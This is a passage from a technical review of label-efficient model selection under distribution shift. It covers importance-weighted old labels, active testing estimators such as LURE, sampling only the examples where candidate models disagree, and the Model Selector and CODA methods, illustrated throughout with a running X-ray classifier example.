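With s = 0.75, E[w²] is 1.59, and 500 old labels are worth about 314. With s = 0.71, it is 5.57, and they are worth about 90. E[w²] becomes infinite when the source variance s² is 1/2 or less (s of about 0.707 or less), because the source then has so few extreme inputs that the occasional one gets an enormous weight. The variance of the estimate is then infinite too, unless the candidates rarely disagree on extreme inputs.

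A change in the mean can make old labels less useful by just as much. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by μ, then E[w²] = exp(μ²). With a shift of one standard deviation, 500 old labels are as useful as 184 fresh ones. With a shift of two, E[w²] is exp(4), or about 55, and the same 500 labels are as useful as about nine fresh ones. Choosing with them would give the wrong classifier about 35% of the time, and matching 160 fresh labels would take about 8,900 old ones.

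A team can estimate its effective sample size from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw². Lawal and colleagues did this for seven datasets and found that, when source and target overlapped, the effective sizes ranged from 7 for yacht measurements to 203 for jet engines. For a ship's gas turbine, the effective size was 594 with no change in the data and fell to 130 with the change.

Better estimates of the weights would not have solved this. The weighted method gives no error range when too few labels carry most of the weight. On six datasets where the exact weights were known, it gave no range 28% of the time with the exact weights and 26% of the time with estimated ones.

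### An unbiased estimate that is usually too low

The effective sample size describes how widely an estimate varies, but not whether it varies evenly in both directions. Uneven variation was a problem in work on regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Each strength gives a different model, so choosing the strength is a form of model selection.

Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, chose a regularization strength using 100 artificial source examples and repeated the experiment 100 times. When each class varied four times as much in the target data as in the source, the best strength was 296 on average. Unweighted source data led to a choice of 4, and even the exact weights raised it only to 77.

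Two years later, Kouw and Loog offered an explanation in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018). They used the first pair of distributions above, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1, and computed the exact weights. They drew 10,000 sets of source examples at each of six sizes, from 2 to 64 examples per set, and used each set to estimate one fixed classifier's average squared error on the target data.

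The estimates were correct on average, but most of the small samples gave too low an error. At the smallest size this happened in about two thirds of samples, and a smaller number of large overestimates made up the difference. (The paper's abstract reverses these directions, but its results and conclusion agree.)

They then used each sample to choose the strength of the penalty. The right value was about 0.28. With two examples per sample, the chosen value was on average about 1 too high for samples with low error estimates and about 2 too low for the rest. The difference between the two groups shrank as the samples grew and had nearly disappeared by 32 examples. If the source varies more than the target, both errors go the other way.

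The figure of thirty-two examples comes from a mild shift with a single input variable. Kouw and Loog expect that more variables would require more data, and larger weights should too.

The hospital example shows the cause. Suppose only 1% of the old X-rays are from portable machines, so each has a weight of 50. About 61% of samples of 50 old labels will contain no portable images, and in these samples B leads by one point on average. In the other 39%, A leads by about 14 points on average. Across all samples, A's average lead is the correct five points, but the team has only one sample, which probably contains no portable images.

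### Later attempts to steady the weights

One approach is to reduce the number of input features before computing the weights, as Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) recommend in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They proved that adding features can never raise the effective sample size of the underlying distributions, and doing so usually lowers it. For example, if 16 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, E[w²] is exp(16 × 0.25), or exp(4), the same as when one feature shifts by two standard deviations.

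Dropping features is safe for choosing a model only if those features don't affect which candidate is right. If the hospital ignored the type of machine, every X-ray would have a weight of 1. The effective sample size would be the full 500, and the team would most likely pick B.

A second approach is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 counts every example equally, while setting it to 1 applies the full correction. Kimura and Hino also describe relative weights, which divide the target probability by a mixture of the source and target probabilities and so cannot exceed a fixed limit. Both methods reduce noise but add some bias.

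Setting λ to one half raises the effective sample size of the hospital's 500 old labels from 180 to 400, but it also shrinks the measured gap from 5 points to 1.5 and raises the chance of picking B from 6% to 22%. Flattening does more harm than good here because the correction is what puts A ahead. It would do less harm if A led on both kinds of machine.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out that the best power depends on unknowns such as how severe the shift is, so they combine the results from several powers instead of choosing one. Their method is for training a prediction rule, but a team choosing between finished models can apply the idea by checking whether the same candidate wins with λ at 0, one half and 1. If the winner changes, the choice depends on the correction, which is a reason to trust the old labels less.

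Control variates reduce noise without flattening the weights. The exact weights average 1 over the source data, so a sample whose weights average more than 1 contains too many examples with large weights. Suppose the 500 old X-rays include 60 portable ones instead of the expected 50. The weights then average 1.089, and the estimated gap is about 6.2 points instead of 5. Multiplying the excess of 0.089 by the typical effect of the weights on the gap gives a correction of 1.2 points, and subtracting it returns the estimate to 5.

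*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced deep embedded validation, which combines this correction with weights based on each candidate's internal features. These features are the numbers a neural network computes from an image before it gives an answer. The candidates had been trained to make them similar for source and target images, so the weights were less extreme.

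Their hardest test used computer-generated images as the source and photographs as the target. The candidates were versions of one model trained with different settings.

| How the model was chosen | Its accuracy on the target data |
|---|---|
| Unweighted source labels | 66.4% |
| Source labels weighted using a standard network's features | 54.7% |
| Source labels weighted using each candidate's own features | 70.2% |
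| The same, with a control variate | 72.4% |
| Target labels | 72.6% |

Using poor weights was nearly 12 points worse than using none, while the full method did almost as well as choosing with target labels. That success may not carry over to unrelated models, because they haven't been trained to make the two kinds of image look alike. Kay and colleagues are wary of weighted source accuracy and other label-free methods. Their own method starts instead from the candidate models' consensus on the target data.

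### When errors in the weights cancel

Errors in the weights matter less when choosing between candidates than when measuring their accuracy. If every weight is 10% too high, the estimated gap is 10% too large, but its sign stays the same. Examples where both candidates are right or both are wrong have D = 0, so errors in their weights don't affect the choice. For A and B, these examples make up 85% of the target data.

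Errors in the remaining weights matter only if they favour one candidate enough to change the order. In the hospital example, A is ahead whenever portable machines produce more than about 14% of the new X-rays. The true share is 50%, so the team could estimate it at 20% and still choose correctly, even though it would estimate A's lead at less than one point.

The errors do not cancel when they fall mainly on examples where one candidate does better. For example, a team that missed most of the portable images would be discarding the examples where A outperforms B. Some cancellation is also lost when each candidate has its own weights, as in deep embedded validation, because an error in A's weights then changes A's score but not B's.

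Computing the weights from a candidate's own features carries another risk. If B's features don't distinguish portable from fixed machines, the classifier that sets the weights may be unable to separate the old images from the new ones. The weights would then barely correct B's old score, even though B does much worse on the portable images.

### What no weighting can repair

Weighting the old labels can't make up for a part of the target data that has no examples in the source. Suppose the hospital had no old portable X-rays. From the old labels, the team would learn that B is two points ahead on fixed machines, but nothing about the portable images that make up the other half of the new data. The team can still limit the possible difference by using the candidates' disagreement. Exactly one of them is right on 20% of portable images, so A's lead there must be between −20 and +20 points,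 and its overall lead between −11 and +9. If that whole range had been on one side of zero, the team could have chosen without new labels. Because the range includes zero, the team needs some labels from portable machines.

The effective sample size does not reliably warn of this problem, because it measures how evenly the weights are spread over the old examples, not whether those examples resemble the target data. In one of Lawal and colleagues' tests, the source contained only concrete up to 28 days old and the target only older concrete, so the two did not overlap. The estimated effective sample size was 60, higher than the 38 in their milder test of the same material. The weighted method gave no answer for 97% of the target examples, and only 67% of the error ranges it did give contained the true value, when 95% should have.

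Changes in the right answers are harder to notice, because the inputs may look the same as before. Lawal and colleagues also tested an air-quality sensor on data from before and after the start of December. For any one measurement, at most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the earlier range, but winter conditions and the sensor's ageing had changed how its readings related to the true pollution level. Weights that depend only on the readings cannot correct this. The colour simulation has the same problem, since a colour that pointed to one answer in training points to the opposite answer afterwards.

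Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a general limit of this kind in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They studied classifiers that return a set of plausible answers when a single answer is too uncertain, using thresholds to decide which answers to include. They constructed two possible targets with the same source labels and unlabelled inputs but different correct thresholds, so even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two.

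Their proof concerns thresholds, not rankings, but a similar argument works for A and B. If the correct answers were reversed on the 15% of target examples where exactly one classifier is right, B, not A, would lead by five points. The old labels, the new inputs and both classifiers' predictions would be unchanged, so any method that uses only these must make the same choice in both cases.

The result applies when the data may change in any way. It doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift, because those assumptions exclude one of the two possible targets. But unlabelled data cannot show whether covariate shift holds, since the assumption is about the correct labels.

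Labels from the target data remove the ambiguity. Han and colleagues show that an audit can estimate the thresholds to within an acceptable error ε, with a stated confidence. The number of labels needed per class grows as 1/ε², and only slowly with the number of classes.

One can use a small audit to check the old labels, then choose a classifier using both the old and the fresh labels. In the hospital example, someone using only 80 fresh labels would choose the wrong classifier about 12% of the time. Adding the 500 weighted old labels reduces this to about 3%, if covariate shift holds.

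Testing whether covariate shift holds takes many fresh labels, however. Suppose the right answers have changed so much that the weighted old labels put B five points ahead, when A actually leads by five. To detect this conflict 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the team would need about 660 fresh labels. It needs only 160 to choose between A and B without the old ones. A team with a few dozen fresh labels therefore has to justify covariate shift from what it knows about how the data changed, because it has too few labels to test the assumption.

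## Active testing: labelling the examples that say most about a model's error

Random sampling uses most of its labels on answers that were never much in doubt. When B is right on 85% of X-rays, about 85 of every 100 labels only confirm that it was right. Active testing labels more of the likely mistakes, then corrects the error estimate for the uneven sampling. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues designed it in *Active Testing* (2021) to measure the error of a single model. Choosing between models requires a different way of sampling.

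Active testing has a similar name to active learning, which picks examples to train a model on, but the two need different examples. An X-ray so ambiguous that experts disagree about it teaches a model little, so active learning tends to avoid it. A test still has to count such images, because the model will be given them in use.

### Guess, draw, label, weight

The method starts with a surrogate, a second model that predicts the unknown labels. Here the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, so if B predicts "pneumonia" and the surrogate gives pneumonia a 70% chance, B's expected loss on that X-ray is 0.3. The team draws one X-ray at random, with each X-ray's chance proportional to its expected loss, and an expert labels it. The team can then retrain the surrogate on the new label before drawing again.

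The draw has to be random. If the team always labelled the X-ray with the highest expected loss, some X-rays could never be selected, and no weighting could correct for the model's mistakes on them. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate is then too low by exactly the loss on the examples left out.

An X-ray with a higher chance of selection must also count for less in the error estimate. This is the importance weighting of the previous section, except that the team knows the weights exactly because it set the sampling probabilities itself. It also doesn't have to assume covariate shift, because the labels come from the target data.

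Let the pool hold N examples, of which the team labels b. Let ℓₖ be the loss on the kth example drawn, and qₖ the probability with which the team drew it from those still unlabelled. The estimator of Farquhar and colleagues is

estimated error = (1/b) Σ vₖℓₖ, where

vₖ = 1 + (N − b)/(N − k) × [1/((N − k + 1)qₖ) − 1].

At the kth draw, the team already knows the losses on the earlier examples, and ℓₖ/qₖ is an unbiased estimate of the total loss on the rest. Adding the known losses to this estimate and dividing by N gives an estimate of the error on the whole pool. A plain average of these estimates, one per draw, would count early draws too heavily. With five X-rays and two labels, the first would get a weight of 1.2 and the second 0.8, even if both draws were purely random. The formula combines the estimates so that each draw has an expected weight of 1. If all the probabilities are equal,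 it becomes the ordinary average of the labelled losses. Farquhar and colleagues call it the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE.

### Five X-rays and two labels

Suppose a pool has five X-rays and B is wrong only on the fifth, so its true error is 20%. The surrogate estimates the chance of a mistake as 10% for each of the first three, 20% for the fourth and 50% for the fifth. These happen to add up to 100%, so they are also the probabilities for the first draw. With N = 5 and b = 2, the weights simplify to v₁ = 0.25 + 0.15/q₁ and v₂ = 0.25/q₂.

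If the team draws the fifth X-ray first, its weight is 0.25 + 0.15/0.5 = 0.55. Whichever X-ray the team draws second has a loss of zero, so the estimate is 0.55/2 = 27.5%. The other cases work the same way, except that the team rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% after the first draw.

| What the team draws | Chance | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth X-ray first | 50.0% | 27.5% |
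| One of the first three, then the fifth | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| The fourth, then the fifth | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Never the fifth | 20.8% | 0% |

Multiplying each estimate by its chance and adding the results gives exactly 20%. Without the weights, the team would report 50% whenever it drew the fifth X-ray, and its estimates would average about 40%, twice the true figure. Random sampling is also right on average, but it gives either 0% or 50%, and its variance is more than five times that of the weighted estimate.

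### What the surrogate has to get right

If the team knew B's losses in advance, it would always draw the fifth X-ray first. The weight would be 0.4 and the estimate 0.4/2, which is 20% every time. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this on real data. When they gave the sampler the true labels, a single label was enough to get the exact answer. In practice the true loss is unknown, so the sampler uses the expected loss. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) recommend using the square root of the expected squared loss instead, which allows for the surrogate's uncertainty. For right-or-wrong scores this is the square root of the chance of a mistake, so an X-ray with a 50% chance of a mistake is drawn 2.2 times as often as one with a 10% chance, rather than the five times that expected loss would give.

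A surrogate that is confidently wrong makes the estimate much less precise. If its guesses for the first and fifth X-rays were swapped, it would rate B's one mistake as probably correct. The weighted estimate would still be 20% on average, but the team would miss the mistake in three audits out of four and report zero. In the rest, it would report between 62.5% and 112.5%. The variance would be more than twice that of random sampling.

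The easiest surrogate to get is the model under test, but it is usually a bad one because its predictions always match the ones being tested. Kossen and colleagues tried this with an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, and did worse than random sampling. A random forest, which is a quite different kind of model and takes little compute, beat every other surrogate they tried there. In another test, five small networks together made a better surrogate than one larger network. A surrogate seems to be useful mostly because it makes different mistakes from the candidate.

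With good surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two standard image collections, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 classes. The classifiers were trained on data like the test data, so these results don't show how many fewer labels active testing would need after the data shifts.

### Letting the surrogate fill in the missing labels

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, drop the weights altogether. Their estimate is the surrogate's expected loss averaged over the whole pool:

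estimated error = (1/N) Σ (expected loss on example i).

For the five X-rays this is (10 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 50)/5 = 20%. The new labels affect the estimate only by improving the surrogate. No single label can have a very large weight, so the variance is usually much lower. Each retraining also updates the surrogate's guesses for every example.

The drawback is that errors in the surrogate's guesses bias this estimate. If the surrogate halved all its guesses, the estimate would fall to 10%, while LURE's sampling probabilities, and so its estimates, would stay the same. More labels reduce the bias only if the surrogate learns from them. Bias can also do more harm when choosing between models than when measuring one model's error. A fully confident surrogate that was a copy of B would put B's error at zero and A's at 15%, the share of examples on which the two models disagree, and the team would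 choose B.

The most relevant experiment for shifted data used a digit classifier trained on 2,000 handwritten digits with every seven removed. The pool of 60,000 digits included sevens. With regular retraining, the surrogate's average predicted loss was closer to the true loss than the estimates from LURE or random sampling. LURE's error occasionally rose sharply when it drew a digit with a much higher loss than the surrogate predicted, for example because the digit was ambiguous or mislabelled.

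Sampling examples in proportion to their expected loss selected almost only sevens, and the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. The 2022 paper therefore introduces a rule that favours examples whose labels could still improve the surrogate and would noticeably change the estimate.

In three further tests with no shift, a surrogate trained only on source data, using no test labels, beat LURE using up to 50. This result depends on the source and target data being alike. When Kossen and colleagues left the surrogate fixed in the missing-sevens test, both methods did poorly at every label budget.

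### Active testing for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the compute in three ways. They built the surrogate by putting a small number of randomly chosen labelled examples in a language model's prompt (in-context learning), and never updated it. They used a surrogate smaller than the model under test. They also showed that the sampler can choose questions using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so the model under test only has to answer the questions that the team labels.

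They tested this with Meta's Llama 2 models on film reviews, financial news, hate speech and telling subjective from objective sentences. To keep the comparison fair, random sampling got extra labels to match those in the prompt. Across all settings and budgets of 1 to 400 labels, the median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so about 68 active labels would give the same error as 100 random ones. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times its size.

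A fixed surrogate failed on the missing sevens but worked here, probably because the examples in the prompt came from the test data itself. Using this surrogate to fill in the labels, as in the 2022 method, mostly gave much worse results than LURE. The scores were logarithmic losses, which penalise a confident mistake far more than an uncertain one, so a team that counts right and wrong answers may save a different number of labels.

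In one case, the larger surrogate did badly at evaluating a Llama model on the film reviews, although the smaller one had coped with the same data. The cause was wrong labels: 75% of the 45 reviews on which the model had the highest loss were mislabelled, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. For a mislabelled review, a strong surrogate predicts the low loss that the model would have under the correct label, so the review is rarely chosen. When it is chosen, the wrong label makes a correct answer count as a mistake, and that mistake has a large weight in the estimate. Dorner and Hardt showed that one label per example is usually the best use of money, but here it would be sensible to have a second expert check any example with a large weight, whatever the first label was.

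A team runs an audit only once, so it can't see how much its estimate would vary from one audit to the next. Berrada and colleagues propose a bootstrap check, which resamples the weighted losses many times and measures how much their average moves. Their nominal 95% intervals for the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and in most runs about 94% of the time from 100 labels onwards. The check was much less accurate below 100 labels, when a team needs it most. With the swapped guesses for the five X-rays, three audits in four would find no mistakes, so all the resampled losses would be zero and the check would give a margin of error of zero.

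In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, however, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that two versions of LURE failed to beat random sampling on four question sets for models that write out their answers. The surrogate was often confident where the model under test was not, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate.

Their alternative runs each question through the surrogate ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. It then samples at random within each group, drawing more labels from the groups likely to have mixed results. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 random ones. With their settings, a question in the most heavily sampled group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as one in the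 least sampled group, apart from rounding. That keeps the weights nearly equal, which probably explains why the savings are dependable but modest.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the variance of LURE with a control variate, which deep embedded validation also used, on old labels. A model that takes little compute to run predicts every label in the pool, and these predictions give each example a predicted loss. If the sampled examples have a higher predicted loss than the pool as a whole, the method adjusts the estimate downwards. The best adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance. The full adjustment helps only when ρ is above about 0.5, and otherwise adds noise. A half-strength adjustment helps when ρ is above about 0.25.

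Outside language tasks, too, active testing often improves only modestly on random sampling. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used a surrogate model to predict how well a robot would do under different conditions. Choosing trials actively typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100, and the paper describes random testing as a strong baseline.

### Comparing two models directly

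The savings are far larger when the aim is to find the better model. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the sampling probabilities that give a test of the difference between two models the most power. With D as before (A's score minus B's on a single example), an example x should have a probability proportional to

√E[(D − Δ)² | x].

Where A and B agree, D is zero and the formula gives Δ, or 0.05. Where they disagree, it gives a value close to 1, so it draws a disagreement about 20 times as often as an agreement. If the team has no idea which model is right on a given example, Sawade and colleagues simplify the rule to sampling uniformly from the disagreements, which they found worked almost as well as the full rule.

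For two yes/no classifiers, the simple rule may even be better than the full formula. With A and B's true figures, the full formula would use 22% of its labels on examples where A and B agree. Those labels only help to estimate the total of the weights, and a team that has already counted the disagreements in its pool doesn't need them.

Model A is right on two thirds of the disagreements. Labelling 23 of them at random is enough to show A ahead 95% of the time. Random sampling from the whole pool takes 160 labels to do as well, because 136 of them go to examples that cannot show which model is better. Sampling only the disagreements needs no surrogate model, and every label has the same weight.

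In experiments by Sawade and colleagues, active comparison saved 70% to 90% of the labels with two models. One task was choosing between spam filters trained on data of different ages, which resembles the situation of a team whose data has changed. The experiments also included a method that chose examples to estimate each model's error separately. When labelling continued until the difference was statistically significant or the labelling budget ran out, active comparison used the fewest labels and picked the worse model least often.

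### Why measuring every model costs more

Scoring each model accurately would show which is better, but it takes more labels than choosing between them does. Measuring B's accuracy to within 2.5 points, half the gap between A and B, at 95% confidence takes about 780 random labels. If active testing cut that to a quarter, its best result on the image collections, it would still take about 195 labels, more than it takes to choose between A and B by random sampling.

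Part of the waste comes from mistakes the two models share. Suppose the team runs active testing on both, splitting the labels equally, with a surrogate so good that it picks only X-rays the model being tested gets wrong. Half of A's mistakes are shared with B, and a third of B's are shared with A. About 42% of the labels would then go to X-rays that both models get wrong, and those labels cannot affect the choice. Active testing is the right tool for checking later whether the chosen model clears a fixed threshold.

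With more than two candidates, Sawade and colleagues average the best sampling probabilities for each pair over all pairs. This still saved about 70% of the labels when choosing among 13 object recognisers. But the average weights every pair equally. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and only nine of those include the best candidate, so many of the labels may mainly help to rank models that nobody will deploy.

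Matsuura and Hara (2023), in *Performance comparison of multiple models with a small amount of labeling*, started from active testing, which handles one model at a time, and developed a method for comparing several. Their variance minimization approach (VMA) adaptively chooses which examples to label so that the estimated differences between the candidates' losses have a small variance. Hara, Matsuura and colleagues (2024), in *Active Model Selection*, report that VMA picks the best model efficiently on real datasets.

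VMA must estimate the candidates' losses before the labels arrive, which, as Okanovic and colleagues point out, is a drawback for a team that sees only the candidates' answers. Kay and colleagues move further from active testing. They judge a method only by the regret of the model it currently picks, so the method can label whichever examples best separate the candidates.

### The first few dozen labels

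Weighted estimates are least reliable when few examples are labelled, as in this problem. The surrogate is least accurate before it has seen any target labels, and the weights it sets then are permanent. Retraining it later improves the next draws but, as Kossen and colleagues noted in 2022, doesn't change the weights of earlier ones.

A common safeguard is to make a fixed share of the draws completely random. If that share is a tenth, no example can have a weight much above ten, but the audit can still mislead. Suppose the surrogate tends to make the same mistakes as B, and wrongly rates B as unlikely to err on 6% of the pool, where only A is right. These X-rays are drawn at a tenth of their normal rate, so each has a weight of ten. About 79% of audits with 40 labels will contain none of them, and in those audits B leads by about one point on average. In the other 21%, each one drawn moves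 the estimate 25 points towards A. As with the rare portable X-rays, the estimate is right on average, but most teams would see B ahead. With 160 labels, 38% of audits would still contain none of these X-rays.

Raising the random share to a fifth halves the largest weight, but more of the labels are then chosen as random sampling would choose them. For A and B, it is better to label only the X-rays on which the two models disagree. The troublesome X-rays make up 40% of these disagreements, so a team that draws 23 disagreements to label can expect about nine troublesome ones, each with the same weight as any other.

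## Labelling the examples that separate the candidates

A team that only has to choose between A and B can label a random sample of their disagreements, since other labels can't change the order. The number it needs follows from the random-sampling formula. On a disagreement, D is always 1 or −1. Its average there is g = Δ/d, which is 1/3 for A and B, and its variance is 1 − g², so the formula becomes

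n = z²(1 − g²)/g² = 2.706 × (8/9)/(1/9) ≈ 22.

The normal approximation is slightly optimistic for so few labels, and an exact calculation gives 23.

| Gap (Δ) | Discordance rate (d) | Random labels for a 95% chance of picking correctly | Disagreement labels for the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 38 | 5 |
| 5 points | 15% | 160 | 23 |
| 1 point | 15% | 4,060 | 610 |
| 1 point | 5% | 1,350 | 65 |

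Labelling only the examples on which the candidates disagree takes roughly d times as many labels as random sampling, where d is the share of examples on which they disagree. The saving is therefore largest for candidates that rarely disagree. For two versions of the same system that score one point apart, random sampling needs far more labels than most budgets allow, while this method needs 65.

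Labelling only the disagreements takes fewer labels, but the unlabelled pool still has to be about as large as the random sample would have been. Finding 23 disagreements takes about 150 unlabelled X-rays when d is 15%, and finding 65 takes 1,300 when d is 5%.

The team needs more labels when a task has more than two possible answers, because the candidates can then give different wrong answers, and labelling such an example doesn't help choose between them. It also needs more when experts make mistakes, which they probably do more often on disagreements because these tend to be harder cases. If the expert is right on 90% of the disagreements, the team needs about 35 labels instead of 23. At 80%, it needs 65.

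### What these labels cannot measure

Suppose A is right on 15 of the 23 disagreements and B on 8. Their scores on these examples, 65% and 35%, are far below their true accuracies of 90% and 85%. The team can still estimate the accuracy gap because it has counted the disagreements in its pool, which make up 15% of the examples. The estimate is 0.15 × (15 − 8)/23, or about 4.6 percentage points.

Each classifier's accuracy also depends on the other 85% of X-rays, which nobody has labelled. A's accuracy is 90% if both classifiers are wrong on 5% of the pool and 65% if both are wrong on 30%, but the 23 labels would be the same in either case. A team that must also show that the winner clears an accuracy threshold therefore needs a separate random sample, because labelling only the disagreements never reveals the mistakes that the candidates share, however serious they are.

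### A running estimate of which candidate is best

With ten candidates, the other nine can each differ from A on a different 15% of X-rays, so at least two candidates might disagree on nearly every X-ray. Many of those disagreements are between candidates that have no real chance of being the best. To favour the X-rays with useful disagreements, the team needs a running estimate of which candidate is best.

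Okanovic and colleagues' method, Model Selector, starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being best. Its only parameter, ε, is nominally the best candidate's chance of getting an example wrong. After each label, the method multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε if the candidate was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a third classifier, C, joins A and B, so each starts at 1/3, and ε is 0.45. On the first X-ray, A and C predict pneumonia, B does not, and the expert finds pneumonia. The products are 0.55/3 for A and C and 0.45/3 for B, with a total of 1.55/3. Dividing by the total gives

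A: 0.55/1.55 = 35.5%, B: 0.45/1.55 = 29.0%, C: 0.55/1.55 = 35.5%.

If A and B are then right on a second X-ray and C is wrong, A rises to 37.9%, and B and C are both at 31.0%.

To choose the next X-ray to label, the method considers each possible label for every unlabelled X-ray and calculates the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely to be best and zero when one is certain to be. The method picks the X-ray with the lowest expected entropy. An X-ray on which all the candidates agree would leave the probabilities unchanged, so it is never worth choosing while there are others on which they disagree. With only A and B, every X-ray they disagree on has the same expected entropy, so the method just labels X-rays on which they disagree. A team should shuffle its pool first, in case the software breaks ties by taking whichever example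 comes first.

Okanovic and colleagues found that values of ε from 0.36 to 0.50 work better than the obvious choice, the best candidate's error rate, which makes the method commit too early. The running example suggests why. A's error rate is 10%, so each label would multiply the odds by nine. But A wins disagreements with B only two to one, so nine to one greatly overstates the evidence from a single win. After a 15–8 split, A is ahead by seven wins, and an ε of 0.1 gives odds of 9⁷, or nearly five million to one. An ε of 0.45 gives about four to one, a probability of 80%. The simple Bayesian calculation used earlier for random samples gives 92%.

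None of this changes which candidate is ahead on a given set of labels, which is always the one with the most right answers, so ε affects the choice only through which examples the expert sees next. But it does mean that the method's probabilities don't reliably measure how likely the choice is to be right.

Okanovic and colleagues set ε without expert labels. They treat the most common prediction for each example as its true label (or draw a prediction at random when there are many classes), run the selection repeatedly with different values of ε, and keep the value that best identifies the model that scores highest on these substitute labels. This value was within 0.01 of the one that the true labels would have given. On data from chemical sensors that had drifted, the procedure chose 0.50, at which labels leave the probabilities unchanged and the method behaves like random sampling.

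The consensus is much less reliable for choosing the model itself. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the candidate that agreed best with these artificial labels was up to 15.9 points less accurate than the most accurate one.

### Starting from the candidates' consensus

Model Selector lowers C's probability by the same factor for every mistake, even though missing a case of pneumonia might be a sign that C is poor at detecting pneumonia in general. CODA, from Kay and colleagues, keeps a confusion matrix for each candidate, which is a table of how often the candidate gives each answer for each true class. One missed case of pneumonia therefore lowers CODA's estimate of C's accuracy on all pneumonia images. The approach builds on a 1979 model that Dawid and Skene first proposed for combining doctors' predictions about patients.

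CODA works in four steps:

1. It adds up the candidates' predictions for each example and takes the most favoured class as a provisional label. Comparing each candidate with these labels gives a first confusion matrix, which CODA blends with a neutral one that is right half the time on every class.
2. It works out the probability that each candidate is the most accurate, allowing for uncertainty in the matrices and weighting each class by how common it appears to be.
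3. It finds the example whose label should do most to reduce the entropy of those probabilities, and asks the expert for that label.
4. It updates the matrices and returns to the second step.

In Kay and colleagues' published settings, the neutral part of the starting matrices alone counts as much as four observed examples per class, while each expert label counts as a hundredth of an example. A hundred labels in one class therefore add only one example's worth of evidence. These labels can still change which model is chosen, because the leading candidates are often so close that a small adjustment reorders them.

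How well this works depends on the task. On the sentence task, CODA's choice before any labelling was 14.8 points below the best candidate, but after 50 labels it chose the best one. On a task with models adapted from photographs to clip art, its choice was 2.3 points below the best with no labels, and the gap was the same after 50 and after 100.

The consensus is still a better starting point than some label-free methods. On 12 tasks that moved between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, choosing by consensus alone lost between 0.1 and 4.8 points. Deep embedded validation lost between 3.5 and 49.3 points on the same tasks, although it had done almost as well as choosing with target labels in its own authors' test.

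### How often CODA picks well, and how badly it can fail

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in all. CODA found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. On most tasks it made the same choices in every run, so "more than half the time" is best read as "on more than half the tasks", and a team cannot tell beforehand whether its own task is one of them.

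Their main measure is cumulative regret, the sum of the regret after each of the first 100 labels, which is lower when a good candidate is found early. CODA had the lowest cumulative regret on 18 of the 26 tasks. The table below, calculated from their results, divides cumulative regret by 100 to give an average shortfall, and also shows the shortfall after the last label. Uncertainty sampling is a simple alternative that labels the examples on which the candidates' combined prediction is least certain.

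| Method | Average shortfall over 100 labels, median task | Tasks within one point of the best after 100 labels | Largest average shortfall on any task after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.3 points | 13 of 26 | 3.3 points |
| Uncertainty sampling | 2.2 points | 19 of 26 | 5.7 points |
| Model Selector | 1.8 points | 19 of 26 | 6.3 points |
| CODA | 0.7 points | 22 of 26 | 56.0 points |

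CODA is clearly best on a typical task, but it also has by far the worst failure, on CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatical. Its cumulative regret there was 6.1 times that of random sampling, and on CivilComments, the toxic-comment task, it was 2.3 times that of random sampling. Random sampling also did better on tumours in tissue slides and on one of the clip-art tasks. CODA's shortfall averaged 1.9 points over all 26 tasks, hardly better than Model Selector's 2.0. CoLA alone accounts for 44% of its total shortfall, and without CoLA the average falls to 1.1.

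On CoLA, more labels made CODA's choice much worse. After 50 labels, its pick was 0.4 points below the best candidate. After 100, it was 56 points below, because CODA had switched to a model that classifies every sentence as ungrammatical. Kay and colleagues attribute this to CODA overestimating the share of ungrammatical sentences, the smaller class, which made that model look much better than it was.

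CODA made the same kind of error on CivilComments. It initially gave the smaller class too much weight, so it underrated the best candidate, which is much weaker on that class. Kay and colleagues regard the two failures as exceptional because CODA did well on other unbalanced tasks, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. But yes/no tasks in which one answer is rare are common in safety work, where most inputs are harmless.

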